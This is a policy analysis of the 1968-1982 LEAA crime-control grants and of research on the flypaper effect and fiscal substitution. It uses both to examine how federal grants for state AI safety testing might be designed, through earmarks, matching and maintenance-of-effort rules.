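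The discretionary money also seems to have paid for more new work than the block grants did. State planning agencies said that 41 percent of it supported innovative programs, 28 percent supported research, demonstrations and pilots, and 8 percent continued existing programs. These categories overlap. Of their block-funded projects, the agencies said that 9 percent had never been tried anywhere, 21 percent were innovative and new to the state, 29 percent were new to the state but already generally accepted elsewhere, and 41 percent had already been tried in other parts of the state. In the ten states visited, though, more than two-thirds of the projects in that last group were new to the place that received the money.

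The two sets of answers are not strictly comparable, because one describes what the money was for and the other how new each project was. But the agencies had no obvious reason to flatter LEAA, so the direction of the difference is believable. Block grants spread established ideas to places that had not tried them, while discretionary grants more often paid for new ones. Spreading established ideas can be the better use of money, since a county that has never tested its benefits software needs a proven test more than an experimental one. Research on how to test frontier models, however, is new work by definition.

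As the program aged, states had a smaller share of their block grants left for new projects. The average state had committed 41 percent of its block grant money to continuing existing projects in 1971 and 58 percent by 1974. Almost every state responded by limiting how long it would support a project, usually to three years or less.

Congress had foreseen that federal discretion carried a political risk. Critics alleged that two large grants to Philadelphia were meant to win support for President Richard Nixon from the city's mayor, Frank Rizzo, before the 1972 election. The Commission examined the 26 largest cities, excluding the eight-city program, and found no general pattern of favoritism. Cities with Democratic mayors had 69 percent of these cities' population and received 70 percent of the money. This makes systematic bias toward Republican mayors unlikely, but it does not rule out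 favoritism in individual grants.

### Whether the grants replaced local money

The Commission asked officials about supplanting. Of 1,226 cities and counties that answered, 2 percent said it happened often and 11 percent said sometimes. Regional planners gave similar answers about local governments, but 36 percent of them thought that supplanting occurred often or sometimes at the state level. State agencies were somewhat more likely to suspect local governments than themselves, and the Commission suggested that each level might be exaggerating the other's faults.

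These answers are weak evidence that supplanting was rare. LEAA's grant rules prohibited supplanting, so an official who answered "often" was admitting to a violation. Even an honest official had to guess what the budget would have been without the grant. In the same survey, state agencies classed nearly a quarter of their projects as routine activities that state or local money would ordinarily support. If that is right, supplanting may have been more common than answers to the direct question suggested.

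The Commission took some reassurance from local officials, who said that they used general revenue sharing for normal operations and buildings, and crime-control grants for new programs. But researchers at the Brookings Institution found that less than a quarter of the revenue sharing money officially reported as going to public safety had paid for new spending there. The crime-control grants went to specific approved projects, so this finding does not apply to them directly, but it shows that official reports of how money was used can be badly wrong about how much new spending it produced.

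Budget totals could not show whether the grants added to state and local spending or replaced it, because the grants were too small. Part C block grants rose from 0.3 percent of state and local criminal justice spending in 1969 to 4.2 percent in 1973. The criminologist Richard Rosenfeld puts the peak for all LEAA money at 5.35 percent of state and local law enforcement spending, in 1975. If every block grant dollar in 1973 had added to spending, the total would have been only about 4 percent higher than if every dollar had replaced local money. But state and local criminal justice spending was already growing by 10 or 11 percent a year, for many reasons unrelated to the grants. Researchers could not separate an effect of at most 4 percent, built up over several years, from that growth without a comparable group of places that received no money. The formula paid every state, so there was no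 such group of states.

### What lasted after the grants ended

The program's defenders could point to projects that states and localities continued with their own money. State agencies estimated that governments had taken over funding for an average of 64 percent of projects, with estimates ranging from 10 to 99 percent. Cities and counties gave higher estimates for their own projects, at 83 and 78 percent respectively.

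The General Accounting Office (GAO) had checked this in 1974 by counting projects. It identified 440 long-term projects whose block grants had ended by July 1973 and found 281 of them, also 64 percent, still operating at about the same level or higher. But 28 of these projects relied on revenue sharing or other federal money, so states and localities had taken over about 58 percent. GAO called this limited success, while the Commission thought it could equally count as surprising success given how tight state and local budgets were. Of the 159 projects that had closed or shrunk sharply, state and project officials thought 95 deserved to continue. Poor planning for the end of federal money was a main reason they did not.

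A high takeover rate is also ambiguous evidence about supplanting. A city may keep paying for a program because it found the program useful after trying it with federal money, which is the change a funder hopes for, or because it would have bought the same service anyway. Both cases look the same in a count of surviving projects.

### Whether crime fell, and how to judge the program

Reported crime rose during these years, and violent crime increased by 57 percent between 1968 and the Commission's study. Nevertheless, 54 percent of state agencies reported great or moderate success in reducing crime or slowing its growth, and about half of the cities and counties surveyed thought their crime rates would have been noticeably higher without the grants. But the agencies also said that only 30 percent of projects had a direct effect on crime, and many officials told interviewers that a significant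 reduction had never been a realistic goal.

GAO's *Federal Crime Control Assistance* (1978) explained that LEAA's programs were hard to evaluate because nobody had a reliable measure of crime or a standard for judging how well the justice system performed. An AI safety grant would be hard to evaluate for the same reason if it began before people agreed on how to measure AI safety.

Modern research has done little to settle LEAA's effect on crime. The closest work concerns the later Local Law Enforcement Block Grants. Worrall's *Effects of Local Law Enforcement Block Grants on Serious Crime* (2008) found that this money seemed to reduce serious crime, though not by adding police officers, which much of it had paid for. But in *Do Federal Law Enforcement Grants Reduce Serious Crime?* (2010), he analyzed 12 years of data from about 5,000 cities and warned researchers to be cautious about crediting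 grants with falls in crime.

The Commission judged the program favorably overall. Stenberg called it "neither as bad as its critics contend" nor as good as its supporters believed, but positive on the whole. He credited it with bringing police, courts and corrections officials together and with funding work that recipients would not otherwise have done. But he thought these officials often stopped cooperating when deciding who would get how much, and that state agencies spent most of their effort distributing money and complying with LEAA's procedures. The Commission wanted Congress to remove the earmarks for corrections and juvenile justice and the limit on salaries. These conclusions depend heavily on what recipients said about themselves, so they are better evidence of how the program worked than of how much it achieved.

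The historian Elizabeth Hinton's *From Social Welfare to Social Control* (2013) treats the 1968 act as the start of a massive federal investment in policing, courts and prisons, and as part of the process that led to the mass incarceration of marginalized Americans. The grants were only about 5 percent of spending, but a small grant can have large effects if it starts programs that states then keep paying for. On Hinton's account, the takeover rate that defenders cited as evidence of success would be evidence of lasting harm.

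## How conditions on the crime-control grants were set and enforced

Every state was entitled to a share of the crime-control money, but LEAA paid it only after approving the state's plan for the year. The agency also wrote guidelines for the plans, attached special conditions to its approvals, audited spending and could withhold money. The Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations concluded that LEAA had enough legal authority over the states but too little commitment to using it. The agency's job of policing the states' use of the money also conflicted with its job of helping the same officials build planning agencies that had barely existed before 1968.

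### The annual plan

Congress wanted each state to consider its police, courts and prisons together in a yearly plan, and it wanted LEAA to judge the plan before paying. By the mid-1970s a plan needed eight parts, including an account of existing services, an analysis of needs, a forecast for several years, the year's proposed programs and a report on past projects.

The first round set a lasting pattern. President Johnson signed the act in June 1968, but LEAA's first administrators didn't take office until late October, and the agency issued its guidelines in November. Any money it had not committed by June 30, 1969, would return to the Treasury. The new Nixon administration also wanted to show it was fighting crime. LEAA's staff, which grew from 25 to 121 over the year, checked the states' plans against a checklist and approved all of them in time to award the full $29 million in block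 grants.

A checklist can show that a plan has a section on courts, but not whether the section is any good. The act also required plans to include "innovations and advanced techniques" and to take adequate account of local needs. Individual LEAA employees decided whether a plan did so, based on what they thought they could reasonably expect from that state. By 1975 LEAA had rejected only a handful of plans outright. The Commission found that LEAA still had no meaningful standards for judging whether a plan was comprehensive or a state agency effective.

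State plans often amounted to lists of projects. Thirty-three planning agencies took no part in planning or budgeting for state criminal justice work beyond the federal grant, although the grant was only a small part of state and local spending. Only nine governors reviewed the plan before it went to LEAA. At least a quarter of the agencies saw little or no use in five of the plan's eight required parts.

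In 1973 Congress defined a comprehensive plan as a "total and integrated analysis" of the state's problems and told LEAA to approve only plans that showed "a determined effort" to improve law enforcement. Reviewers could not measure a plan against either phrase. The Commission gave examples of more concrete tests, such as requiring a state to name its ten highest priorities, award at least 90 percent of its grant within a year, and spend no more than half of it on continuing old projects. But a state could pass all these tests while funding work that did no good. In an AI program, too, a state could meet every deadline and spending limit while testing the wrong systems.

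### The guidelines

LEAA's guidelines turned the general terms of the law into instructions. In the first year they were a series of memoranda, but by 1975 the parts on plans and planning grants ran to 196 pages. Congress caused much of this growth, because LEAA had to apply each amendment to the act as well as general laws on matters such as the environment and historic buildings. For example, a state that wanted to pay for the lease of a facility first had to consult the National Register of Historic Places. However, LEAA itself initiated almost half of the major changes for the 1976 plans.

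The guidelines also tended to arrive late. States had three and a half months to write their plans for fiscal years 1970 and 1971, and about five months for 1974, when they also had to adjust to a new law. A former LEAA administrator described writing the guidelines as a thankless task that never got the attention it deserved. Some states found the requirements so burdensome that they considered leaving the program.

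Many state agencies complained that the guidelines dealt more with financial control than with planning. Only 11 said that the way LEAA applied and enforced them had been very helpful in improving their performance. This is weak evidence about how well the guidelines controlled the states, because officials may dislike a rule that works. More than half of the state directors also thought LEAA's regional offices didn't need to encourage national priorities in state plans, though such encouragement is much of what a funder wants from oversight. But the states generally wanted LEAA to set national standards, assess their performance and tell them which programs had succeeded.

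### Special conditions, audits and the power to withhold money

When a plan had faults and time was short, LEAA could approve it with special conditions. By accepting the grant, the state agreed to correct the faults within a set time. LEAA relied heavily on this practice, which avoided holding up the money. Thirty-two state agencies said their regional office had often attached special conditions, and none said it never had.

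Special conditions were weak because LEAA had already approved the plan. It could enforce a condition only by threatening to stop payments, and the Commission judged the political consequences of a cut-off too great for LEAA to risk one. Several state officials told interviewers that the regional offices had not followed up vigorously. Enforcement had been inconsistent but seemed to be getting firmer by 1975. LEAA could also have delayed approval until the state fixed its plan, and the state would then have borne the consequences of the delay. Only three state agencies said that such delays happened often, and 16 said they had never happened.

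Auditing was another weak point. In 1971 an internal LEAA task force noted "considerable local disdain for compliance with Federal regulations on grant funds". It wanted the agency's auditors to report directly to the administrator and to help states learn to audit their own grants. The same year, a House subcommittee led by Representative John Monagan held hearings on the program. The committee's report said that only a quarter of the action money paid to states had gone on to local governments to fight crime, and that some of what local governments received was sitting in banks. It also described waste on consultants and unneeded equipment, and spending for partisan purposes. Some Republicans called the investigation a partisan attack, and others thought the report exaggerated the abuses. LEAA's administrator, Jerris Leonard, defended the agency but greatly expanded its audit capacity and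 urged states to do the same.

Some observers thought that, under this scrutiny, LEAA and the states had protected themselves by concentrating on the flow of money and had neglected the substance of the programs. Others thought that better accounting was overdue and had not diverted effort from anything else. LEAA created an evaluation office only in October 1973, after Congress had demanded evaluations, which fits the critics' view. But evaluation was also much harder than auditing, because an auditor can establish that a city bought radios at a fair price but not whether the radios helped the police catch offenders.

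The Commission gave conflicting explanations for why LEAA so rarely withheld money. In its history of the agency, it questioned whether LEAA had a clear mandate to set performance standards and whether states would have tolerated them. But in its recommendations, it treated LEAA's authority as clear and blamed a lack of commitment. Both explanations may be partly right. Congress had chosen block grants largely because it did not want federal officials directing local police, so LEAA could not count on congressional support if it stopped a governor's grant over a weak plan.

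The size of the penalty made the problem worse. Stopping a state's whole grant was too harsh a penalty for a late report or a vague section, so small breaches probably cost the state nothing. The rural health program's rule would avoid this if federal officials apply it, because a state that breaks a policy promise loses money in proportion to the points it loses.

### Five administrators in seven years

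Because the standards were so loose, oversight depended on the judgment of LEAA's leaders, who changed often. The agency had five administrators in seven years and spent more than a year in total without a permanent one. Its original design contributed to the turnover. Three administrators ran LEAA together and had to agree unanimously on policy, a rule meant to keep the attorney general from controlling the program. When they disagreed, hiring and policy decisions stalled. One of them, Charles Rogovin, resigned in June 1970, and LEAA then went 11 months without a permanent head.

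The state agencies also changed directors often. Between October 1974 and October 1975, 23 of the 55 appointed new directors, and Stenberg counted 26 by December. Florida had had 15 directors since the program began, and only six states still had their first.

Turnover weakens oversight most when the rules are vague. Much of what a special condition required depended on what a federal official and a state director had worked out, and a condition with a long deadline could easily still be in force after both had left. Their successors sometimes read the same requirement differently. New administrators also reorganized the agency. Leonard gave the regional offices the power to approve plans. His successor, Donald Santarelli, returned control of the discretionary grants to Washington and moved the regional heads to new regions. Richard Velde, who followed him, put more weight on documented compliance.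 GAO found that the discretionary grants reflected these frequent changes in leadership rather than any systematic policy.

Long tenure also carries a risk. Some people defended Santarelli's unpopular transfers by saying that regional heads had grown too close to the states they monitored. Written standards would help with both turnover and this closeness, because they outlast the people who apply them and leave less room for favors. The Commission thought such standards critical because it expected the turnover to continue.

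### Congress takes decisions back

The Commission blamed weak federal oversight for some of the pressure on Congress to earmark the money. Part E, the corrections fund of 1971, was an early earmark. Corrections agencies had found it hard to raise matching money, and the quarter of the action money that states could keep left little for prisons. LEAA itself proposed the fund, which it saw as a way to set a national priority without breaking up the rest of the grant.

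Congress also made concessions to large cities in 1971. Their mayors had complained that suburbs could outvote them on regional planning boards, and 17 of the 30 largest cities had received no planning money in fiscal year 1970. Congress told states to give planning money to major cities and counties, and it let places with at least 250,000 people use action money for councils to coordinate their criminal justice agencies. It also barred LEAA from approving a plan that lacked "adequate assistance" to areas with high crime and heavy law enforcement activity. But it refused to define adequate assistance by a formula, which left LEAA to make another judgment of the kind it tended to avoid.

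President Nixon proposed in 1971 and again in 1973 to end federal approval of state plans, but members of both parties on the House Judiciary Committee were reluctant to give up control. The 1973 act kept plan approval, put a single administrator in charge of LEAA and strengthened the rules on evaluation. It also let large cities and counties submit their own yearly plans to the state. This changed little because they still had to apply for each project separately. In a 1975 survey of the largest cities, 71 percent of the 49 that replied said the new option had made no difference.

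To receive money under the Juvenile Justice and Delinquency Prevention Act of 1974, a state had to keep its crime-control grant spending on juvenile delinquency at or above the fiscal year 1972 level. This floor resembled a maintenance of effort requirement, but it protected one use of the federal grant rather than the state's own spending. In 1976 Congress set the floor as a share, reserving at least 19.15 percent of crime-control appropriations for juvenile delinquency programs. A share rises with the program and does not lose value to inflation.

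The Commission opposed the corrections and juvenile categories because it thought they reduced states' flexibility, added administrative cost and reinforced the divisions between police, courts and prisons that the block grant was supposed to reduce. It also thought that in some states corrections would have gained a fair share of the money anyway, as its supporters learned to write better proposals and won seats on the state boards. It objected that a single national floor on juvenile spending ignored differences between states. Yet it conceded that the categories had so far caused few serious problems.

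Supporters of the categories trusted the state boards less. Stenberg observed that the best-organized groups tended to win at the state level while others appealed to Congress. A corrections official who thought a state plan unfair could hope that LEAA would reject it, which almost never happened, or ask Congress for a guaranteed amount. An earmark suited an agency like LEAA because its staff could check a percentage without judging the quality of a plan. The courts also wanted a category. Judges objected that applying to an executive-branch board compromised their independence, and that only about 6 percent of action money went to purely judicial projects. The Commission preferred to help the courts from LEAA's discretionary fund.

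By 1978 GAO was outlining alternatives to the program, including general aid with few conditions and a shift toward research and evaluation. Congress reorganized the program in 1979, but President Jimmy Carter's budget cuts ended the grant money in 1980, and LEAA closed in 1982. Because budget cuts were the immediate cause, the closure does not by itself show whether block grants worked. Congress later returned to crime-control grants with the Byrne program.

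### A condition left unenforced

Civil rights is the clearest case of a condition LEAA failed to enforce. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars racial discrimination in programs that receive federal money, and the 1973 crime-control act added its own ban, which also covered sex discrimination. LEAA's guidelines required each state agency to name a civil rights compliance officer and to get assurances from the bodies it funded. LEAA had firmer grounds for enforcement here than when a state's plan was vague, because a court could rule that a police department had discriminated.

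The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *LDF Joins Protest of Federally Supported Racism in Law Enforcement Units* reported that Black officers in Columbus and Charlotte had sued over promotions, assignments and discipline, and that Columbus had discharged seven Black officers after a peaceful demonstration. The Fund said LEAA had taken no action in these or other cities to end the practices or the funding. The Fund was an advocate, and the officers' claims were still before the courts, but courts in Massachusetts had already issued orders against discriminatory practices.

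Congress reduced LEAA's discretion in 1976. A finding of discrimination by LEAA, a court or another government agency, made after notice and a chance for a hearing, now started a procedure for cutting off funds. A Justice Department lawsuit could also lead to a suspension. Judge K. K. Hall described how LEAA, following the statute, notified Virginia that it would suspend grant money within 45 days after the United States sued over hiring and employment practices in the state police. A later version of the procedure, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, lists ways for a state or local government to end a suspension, such as complying fully with a court order or prevailing at a hearing. LEAA no longer had to choose to confront a state, but the change did not provide staff to carry out the procedure, and LEAA's civil rights office had trouble meeting its deadlines.

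Meanwhile, six Black people, six women and the National Black Police Association had sued LEAA, the Justice Department and four officials. The U.S. Supreme Court's transcript of the oral argument lists the four as former Attorney General Edward Levi, Velde and two of Velde's subordinates. In their brief, *Velde v. National Black Police Association, Inc. Brief in Opposition to Certiorari*, the plaintiffs accused the officials of willfully and maliciously funding police departments they knew were discriminating.

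A federal trial court dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it in 1980 in *National Black Police Ass'n v. Velde*, with an opinion by Senior Judge David Bazelon. In *Velde v. National Black Police Assn* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court set that ruling aside and sent the case back. Days earlier, the justices had decided in another case that officials are generally immune from damages unless they violated clearly established law. Bazelon (1983) then held that the duty to stop funding discriminatory agencies had been clear under the crime-control act and the Fifth Amendment, but not under Title VI. The damages claims based on the act and the amendment could therefore continue, though one judge dissented.

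The court did not find that the officials had done what the plaintiffs alleged. It held that the duty in the program's own statute was clear enough to expose officials to damages, while the one in the general civil rights law was not. That distinction is still useful to anyone drafting a grant. The ruling came too late to affect how LEAA used its powers, since the agency had closed the year before.

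### How far the evidence reaches

The record is most reliable on how LEAA behaved. It approved nearly every plan, and state officials called its enforcement lax even though they had benefited from it. It is reasonable to expect similar trouble in any program that fixes each state's share by formula, defines its conditions vaguely and whose only penalty is a large one. An AI program would be especially prone to vague conditions, because officials would again have to judge plans in a field without settled standards.

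The case cannot show that tighter conditions would have produced better results. Every state received its grant under broadly the same rules, so there is no group of strictly supervised states to compare with the rest. Loose conditions also coincided with rapid turnover, rushed deadlines and inexperienced state agencies, and nobody can now separate their effects. The Commission finished its research in 1975, before the automatic civil rights triggers existed, so its surveys could not measure whether those firmer rules worked better.

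Crime rates are not a good measure of the grants' effect either. The grants were small, and the Commission noted that family structure, income and education influence crime in ways that police, courts and prisons cannot much affect. Congress could learn more from an AI program by starting it in randomly chosen states a year or two before the others. It could also have federal staff repeat a sample of the safety tests in some states but not others, to see whether the closer checking improves the work.

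## Why a grant for AI safety may not raise spending on AI safety

A state can spend an entire federal grant on AI safety and cut its own budget for the same work by nearly as much, so that total spending barely rises above what it had planned. Economists call money fungible when a recipient can easily shift it like this. The effect of the grant depends on what the state would have spent without it, which no accounts record.

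### The arithmetic of substitution

Let *s* be what the state would spend on AI safety without the grant, *G* the size of the grant, and *k* the share of each extra unrestricted dollar that the state would spend on AI safety. Suppose the state cares how much it spends on each purpose but not which dollars it uses.

An unrestricted grant adds to the state's general funds, so total spending on AI safety is *s* + *kG*. If Congress earmarks the grant for AI safety, the state must spend at least *G* on it, so the total is the larger of *G* and *s* + *kG*. If Congress also enforces a maintenance-of-effort requirement, which bars the state from cutting its own spending, the total is *s* + *G*.

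Suppose a state would spend $4 million of its own money on AI safety without a grant, and would put 5 cents of any extra general dollar into it. An unrestricted $5 million grant raises its AI safety spending to $4.25 million. If the $5 million is earmarked for AI safety, the total rises to $5 million, because the state withdraws all $4 million of its own money. Safety spending grows by $1 million, and the other $4 million in effect pays for roads, schools or tax cuts. If a maintenance-of-effort rule requires the state to keep spending its own $4 million, the total is $9 million.

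If the grant is $3 million, the earmark has no effect. The state would choose to spend $4.15 million even if the money were unrestricted, so it charges $3 million to the grant and adds $1.15 million of its own. In general, an earmark affects spending only when *G* is larger than *s* / (1 − *k*), which is about $4.2 million here.

An earmark raises AI safety spending most in a state that would otherwise spend nothing on it. Such a state would put $250,000 of an unrestricted $5 million grant into AI safety, but all $5 million of an earmarked one. A maintenance-of-effort requirement adds nothing there because the state has no existing spending to maintain. The table shows how the effect of a $5 million grant changes as a state's own planned spending on AI safety grows.

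| State's planned spending without the grant | Total if unrestricted | Total if earmarked | Increase due to the earmarked grant | Total with maintenance of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.25 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| $1 million | $1.25 million | $5 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| $4 million | $4.25 million | $5 million | $1 million | $9 million |
| $6 million | $6.25 million | $6.25 million | $0.25 million | $11 million |

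Many states probably belong in the first row, since few have a budget for testing or auditing AI systems. An earmark alone might work well for a new program for a few years. As legislatures came to see AI testing as an ordinary duty of government, the grant would gradually become general aid, without any state breaking a rule. The planned figure also includes work that a state has not yet begun, so a state that was about to open its own testing office when Congress announced the grant has an *s* well above zero, even though it has no record of spending.

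### Relabeling existing work

A state with no AI safety budget may still spend heavily on similar work. Suppose it spends $4 million a year on computer security reviews, and some of the systems it reviews contain AI. If it renames the reviews "AI safety testing" and charges them to a $5 million grant, it will report $5 million of new safety work, although only $1 million of that work is new.

Maintenance of effort does not help if the law counts only spending already labeled AI safety, because the state's past figure is zero. If Congress counted all computer security spending instead, the state would have to keep up the $4 million, but it could do so by buying more firewalls while cutting its AI testing. A requirement to keep funding the particular staff and contracts the state was already paying for would be harder to evade than one based on either label.

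School districts relabeled existing expenses to charge them to Title I, the main federal program for schools with poor children. Gordon (2003), in *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?*, recounts a 1970 complaint that a New Mexico district had charged arts and crafts to Title I on the theory that they improved children's "small muscle" coordination. AI safety is harder to separate from other work than remedial teaching is. Testing whether outsiders can extract private records from a benefits chatbot is both a security review and a safety test, so a state could relabel an existing security review as AI safety work in good faith.

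### How matching changes the price

A matching grant lowers the price of safety work. If the federal government pays half the cost of each test with no upper limit, a dollar of testing costs the state 50 cents. Suppose the lower price persuades a state that had planned $4 million of testing to buy $6 million. The federal government and the state each pay $3 million, so the state spends $1 million less of its own money than it had planned, but testing grows by $2 million. An earmarked grant of $3 million would have added only $150,000 in the same state. The $2 million increase is an assumption, and a state that cared little about the price would add less.

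A matching grant loses its advantage over a lump sum once a state passes the limit on federal payments. If the federal government pays 80 percent of testing costs, up to $5 million, its money runs out when total spending on testing reaches $6.25 million. A state that wants to spend $8 million pays the full cost of the last dollar, so the grant gives it no more reason to expand testing than a lump sum would. If the federal share is 50 percent, the same $5 million lasts until total spending reaches $10 million, and the state pays only half the cost of its last dollar of testing.

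A lower federal share therefore does more to raise AI safety spending in states with established programs, but it also makes a state with no program more likely to turn the grant down. For that state, an earmark with little or no required match is safer.

### Evidence for the flypaper effect

The arithmetic assumes that a government treats a grant like any other income, and most early studies found that governments do not. *The Flypaper Effect* (Hines and Thaler, 1995) explains that standard theory predicts an unconditional grant will raise a state's spending by 5 to 10 percent of the grant's value, the same as an equal rise in local incomes would, but some estimates were close to 100 percent. The economist Arthur Okun called this the flypaper effect because money seemed to stick where it hit. The theoretical 5 to 10 percent covers everything a state buys, so the worked example's 5 cents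 for AI safety alone is generous.

*The Flypaper Effect* (Inman 2008) put the usual estimates at 30 cents to a dollar of extra public spending for each dollar of grants, compared with 2 to 5 cents for each dollar of extra private income. At the grant rates, the state that had planned to spend $4 million and received $5 million would spend between $5.5 million and $9 million on safety in total.

Inman considered four explanations and preferred a political one, in which voters cannot fully control how officials spend money that arrives from outside. He found the other three insufficient: that some researchers had mistaken matching grants, which lower prices, for lump sums; that others had left out facts that affect both grants and spending; and that voters might misunderstand grants or think of public and private money as separate budgets. The political explanation fits a study he cites, which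 found that spending rose by the full amount of state aid in New York school districts with more than 20,000 students, while aid to smaller districts had about the same effect as income.

He also cites research on the money that states won in a settlement with tobacco companies. States could spend it on anything, but about 20 cents of each dollar went to tobacco control, compared with almost nothing from a dollar of extra private income. So where money comes from can affect how it is spent, even without an earmark, though most of the settlement money went to other uses.

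### Highway grants

A simple comparison of states can exaggerate the flypaper effect, because states that want more of something lobby harder for grants to pay for it. *The Flypaper Effect Unstuck* (Knight 2000) gives the example of Boston's Big Dig, a project to put a highway underground. Massachusetts wanted the project, and its congressman Tip O'Neill, the Speaker of the House, got federal money for it. Grants and highway spending rose together, but the grants may not have caused the spending.

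Knight studied 47 states from 1983 to 1997. In an ordinary regression with controls for each state, an extra dollar of federal highway money was associated with about an extra dollar of highway spending. He then looked only at differences in grants attributable to political power in Congress, measured by seats on the transportation committees, membership of the majority party and length of service. The estimate fell to 12 cents, which he could not distinguish from the effect of an extra dollar of private income. Highway aid is formally a matching program, but almost every state had already spent past the limit on matching funds, so the grants no longer lowered the price of additional roads. Knight suggested that Congress reduce the federal share and raise the limits.

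His result influenced later estimates by the Congressional Budget Office, but it has not held up well. Leduc and Wilson (2022), in *The Road of Federal Infrastructure Spending Passes Through the States*, reproduced it with Knight's own data and then changed one thing at a time. The estimate rose to 53 cents when they allowed for national events that affect all states in the same year, such as recessions, and to $1.56 when they extended the data to 2018. Knight's measures of political power also predicted grants poorly, which makes this kind of estimate unreliable. Leduc and Wilson replaced them with the amounts that federal formulas assigned to each state, which depend largely on road data three years old, and got a much more precise estimate of $1.17. Over six years, each grant dollar added about $1.30.

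For highways, the later study is more convincing because it shows which choices produced the earlier study's result and uses a stronger source of variation. But AI grants may not work as well. States plan roads years in advance, and Congress has funded highways steadily for decades, so a state can commit its own money with some confidence that more federal money will follow.

### School aid

Gordon's study of Title I compared about 7,000 districts before and after the government updated the poverty counts used to allocate grants in 1993. Until the late 1990s, the formula used child poverty counts from the census, which changed only once a decade. When the 1990 counts replaced those from 1980, some districts suddenly gained or lost money although their actual poverty had changed only slightly since the previous year.

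In the first year, an extra dollar of Title I funding raised a district's total revenue by 98 cents. The increase fell to 54 cents after two years and disappeared after three, so evaluators who looked only at the first year would have judged the grant a success. By then, local governments had cut their own contributions by about $1.21 for each dollar gained. The estimates are imprecise, and the third-year result is compatible with anything from a large fall in total revenue to a rise of almost 90 cents, but the cut in local money is too large to dismiss as chance.

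Title I had a different effect when it began. *Local Responses to Federal Grants* (Cascio, Gordon and Reber, 2013) found that its introduction in the South raised school spending by 50 cents per federal dollar. An earlier version of the study, *Federal Aid and Equality of Educational Opportunity*, found an increase of nearly a dollar in Southern districts that had little spending of their own to cut. This is the clearest evidence for the first row of the table, because a recipient cannot withdraw money it was not spending.

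### Police hiring grants

The federal hiring grants that began in 1994 under the Community Oriented Policing Services (COPS) program had stronger protections than Title I. They paid 75 percent of a new officer's salary for three years and required the police department to keep the officer afterwards, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Why Would COPS 2.0 Succeed When COPS 1.0 Failed?*. The economists William Evans and Emily Owens found that ten officers paid for by a grant added seven to a police force on average, Brookings reports.

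Brookings applied this ratio to an estimate of 17,000 officers for 2000, the program's peak year, and concluded that the grants had added 11,900. That is probably too low, because GAO's *Community Policing Grants* describes the 17,000 as officers beyond the number expected without the grants, which already allows for substitution. GAO's estimate of 17,000 is about 3 percent of all officers and comes from a comparison that controlled for earlier hiring trends and other federal spending.

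Critics preferred to cite individual cases. The Heritage Foundation's *The Facts about COPS* reports that Miami received $45.9 million in grants between 1993 and 1997 but gained only 21 officers from 1994 to 1998, or almost $2.2 million per added officer. This suggests substitution but does not prove it, because Miami's force might have shrunk without the grants, and some of the money was for purposes other than hiring.

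Police officers are easier to count than dollars spent on policing, which may explain why the estimates for COPS vary less than those for highways. The effect of an AI grant that paid for additional testers would also be easier to measure if the state reported how many testers it employed before and after the grant.

### Pandemic aid

Congress gave state and local governments nearly $1 trillion in 2020 and 2021. States with small populations received more per resident, partly because every state has two senators. *Where Did Pandemic-Era Fiscal Aid to States Land?* (Clemens, Giesecke and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to estimate that for every $1,000 per resident the federal government committed, state spending had risen by $770 per resident by 2022, which is a strong flypaper effect on total spending.

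But $379 of the increase went to a category made up mostly of administration, which normally takes less than a tenth of state spending. The researchers found no statistically significant increase in spending on health care, education or infrastructure, which had motivated the aid, though their estimates do not rule one out. Another $74 went into public employees' pension funds, although federal rules prohibited putting the aid there. All of that $74 came from states where employees held an above-median share of seats on the pension boards. A state could get around the ban by using the aid for other expenses and paying the money this freed into its pension fund.

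The aid also saved few public jobs for its size. Veuger, Hoxie and Clemens, in *Was Pandemic Fiscal Relief Effective Fiscal Stimulus?*, estimate that the federal government allocated $603,000 for every year of state or local government employment that the aid preserved. COVID-19 testing was an exception. Some of the same economists reported on VoxEU that the aid appeared to help states run more effective testing operations, for which no state had a 2019 budget to withdraw.

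Replacing state money was sometimes a legitimate use of federal funds. Reason (2026) cites a GAO finding that governments used money from the 2021 relief law mostly to replace lost tax revenue and offset economic harm, both of which the law allowed. By March 2025, four years after Congress approved the money, states had spent $156 billion of their $195.8 billion. A study of a grant's first year or two will miss spending that comes this late.

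### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much recipients were already spending. Title I raised spending most in Southern schools that had little local money to withdraw, and least when the grant grew or shrank after decades as part of school budgets. Recipients of COVID-19 testing money also had little spending of their own to withdraw. An AI safety grant would probably start in the same position and move toward Gordon's result as states built their own AI safety budgets.

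A grant's effect on spending can also shrink or grow over time. The effect of Title I faded because school districts set local taxes every year and could gradually reduce them. The effect of highway money grew because highway projects take years to build. AI safety grants are more likely to follow the Title I pattern, because AI testing contracts last a year or two and staff salaries recur.

The studies also measure different things. In the pandemic estimates, aid raised total spending strongly, but researchers could detect little gain for its intended purposes. Judged by total spending alone, the aid would have looked effective. For AI safety, the relevant measure is spending on the intended purpose, which relabeling distorts.

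Some of the difference comes from method. Knight was right that a simple comparison of states confuses the effect of a grant with the wishes of the state that sought it, but his own estimate relied on a weak alternative. Gordon's census switch and the formula amounts in Leduc and Wilson are better because they changed grants for reasons that had little to do with what the recipients wanted.

### Testing whether a state kept up its own spending

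The formula *s* + *G* assumes that the government knows what the state would have spent, but in practice laws use past spending instead. Let *B* be the amount of its own money that the state must keep spending. Total safety spending is then the larger of *B* + *G* and *s* + *kG*. Suppose that the required amount is $4 million, based on an earlier year, but the state would by now have raised its budget to $6 million. With a $5 million grant, the total is $9 million rather than $11 million. The state has complied with the law but has still replaced $2 million of its own money with grant money. In a fast-growing field, a requirement based on past spending soon falls below what the state would have spent without the grant.

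Title I shows how weak such a floor can be. A district's state and local revenue had to be at least 90 percent of the previous year's, either in total or per pupil, whichever suited the district. A district that fell short lost Title I money in proportion to the shortfall. But Title I was about 2 percent of the average district's spending, so a district could cut its own revenue by a dollar for every new federal dollar without coming near the limit. Gordon concluded that stricter enforcement of the rule would not have changed her results.

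The same 90 percent test would be weak even for a narrow AI budget, because each year's floor is based on the previous year's spending, even if that spending had already been cut. A state spending $4 million could cut 10 percent a year and spend less than $2 million after seven years without violating the test. Congress can prevent this by fixing the base year and raising the floor with inflation.

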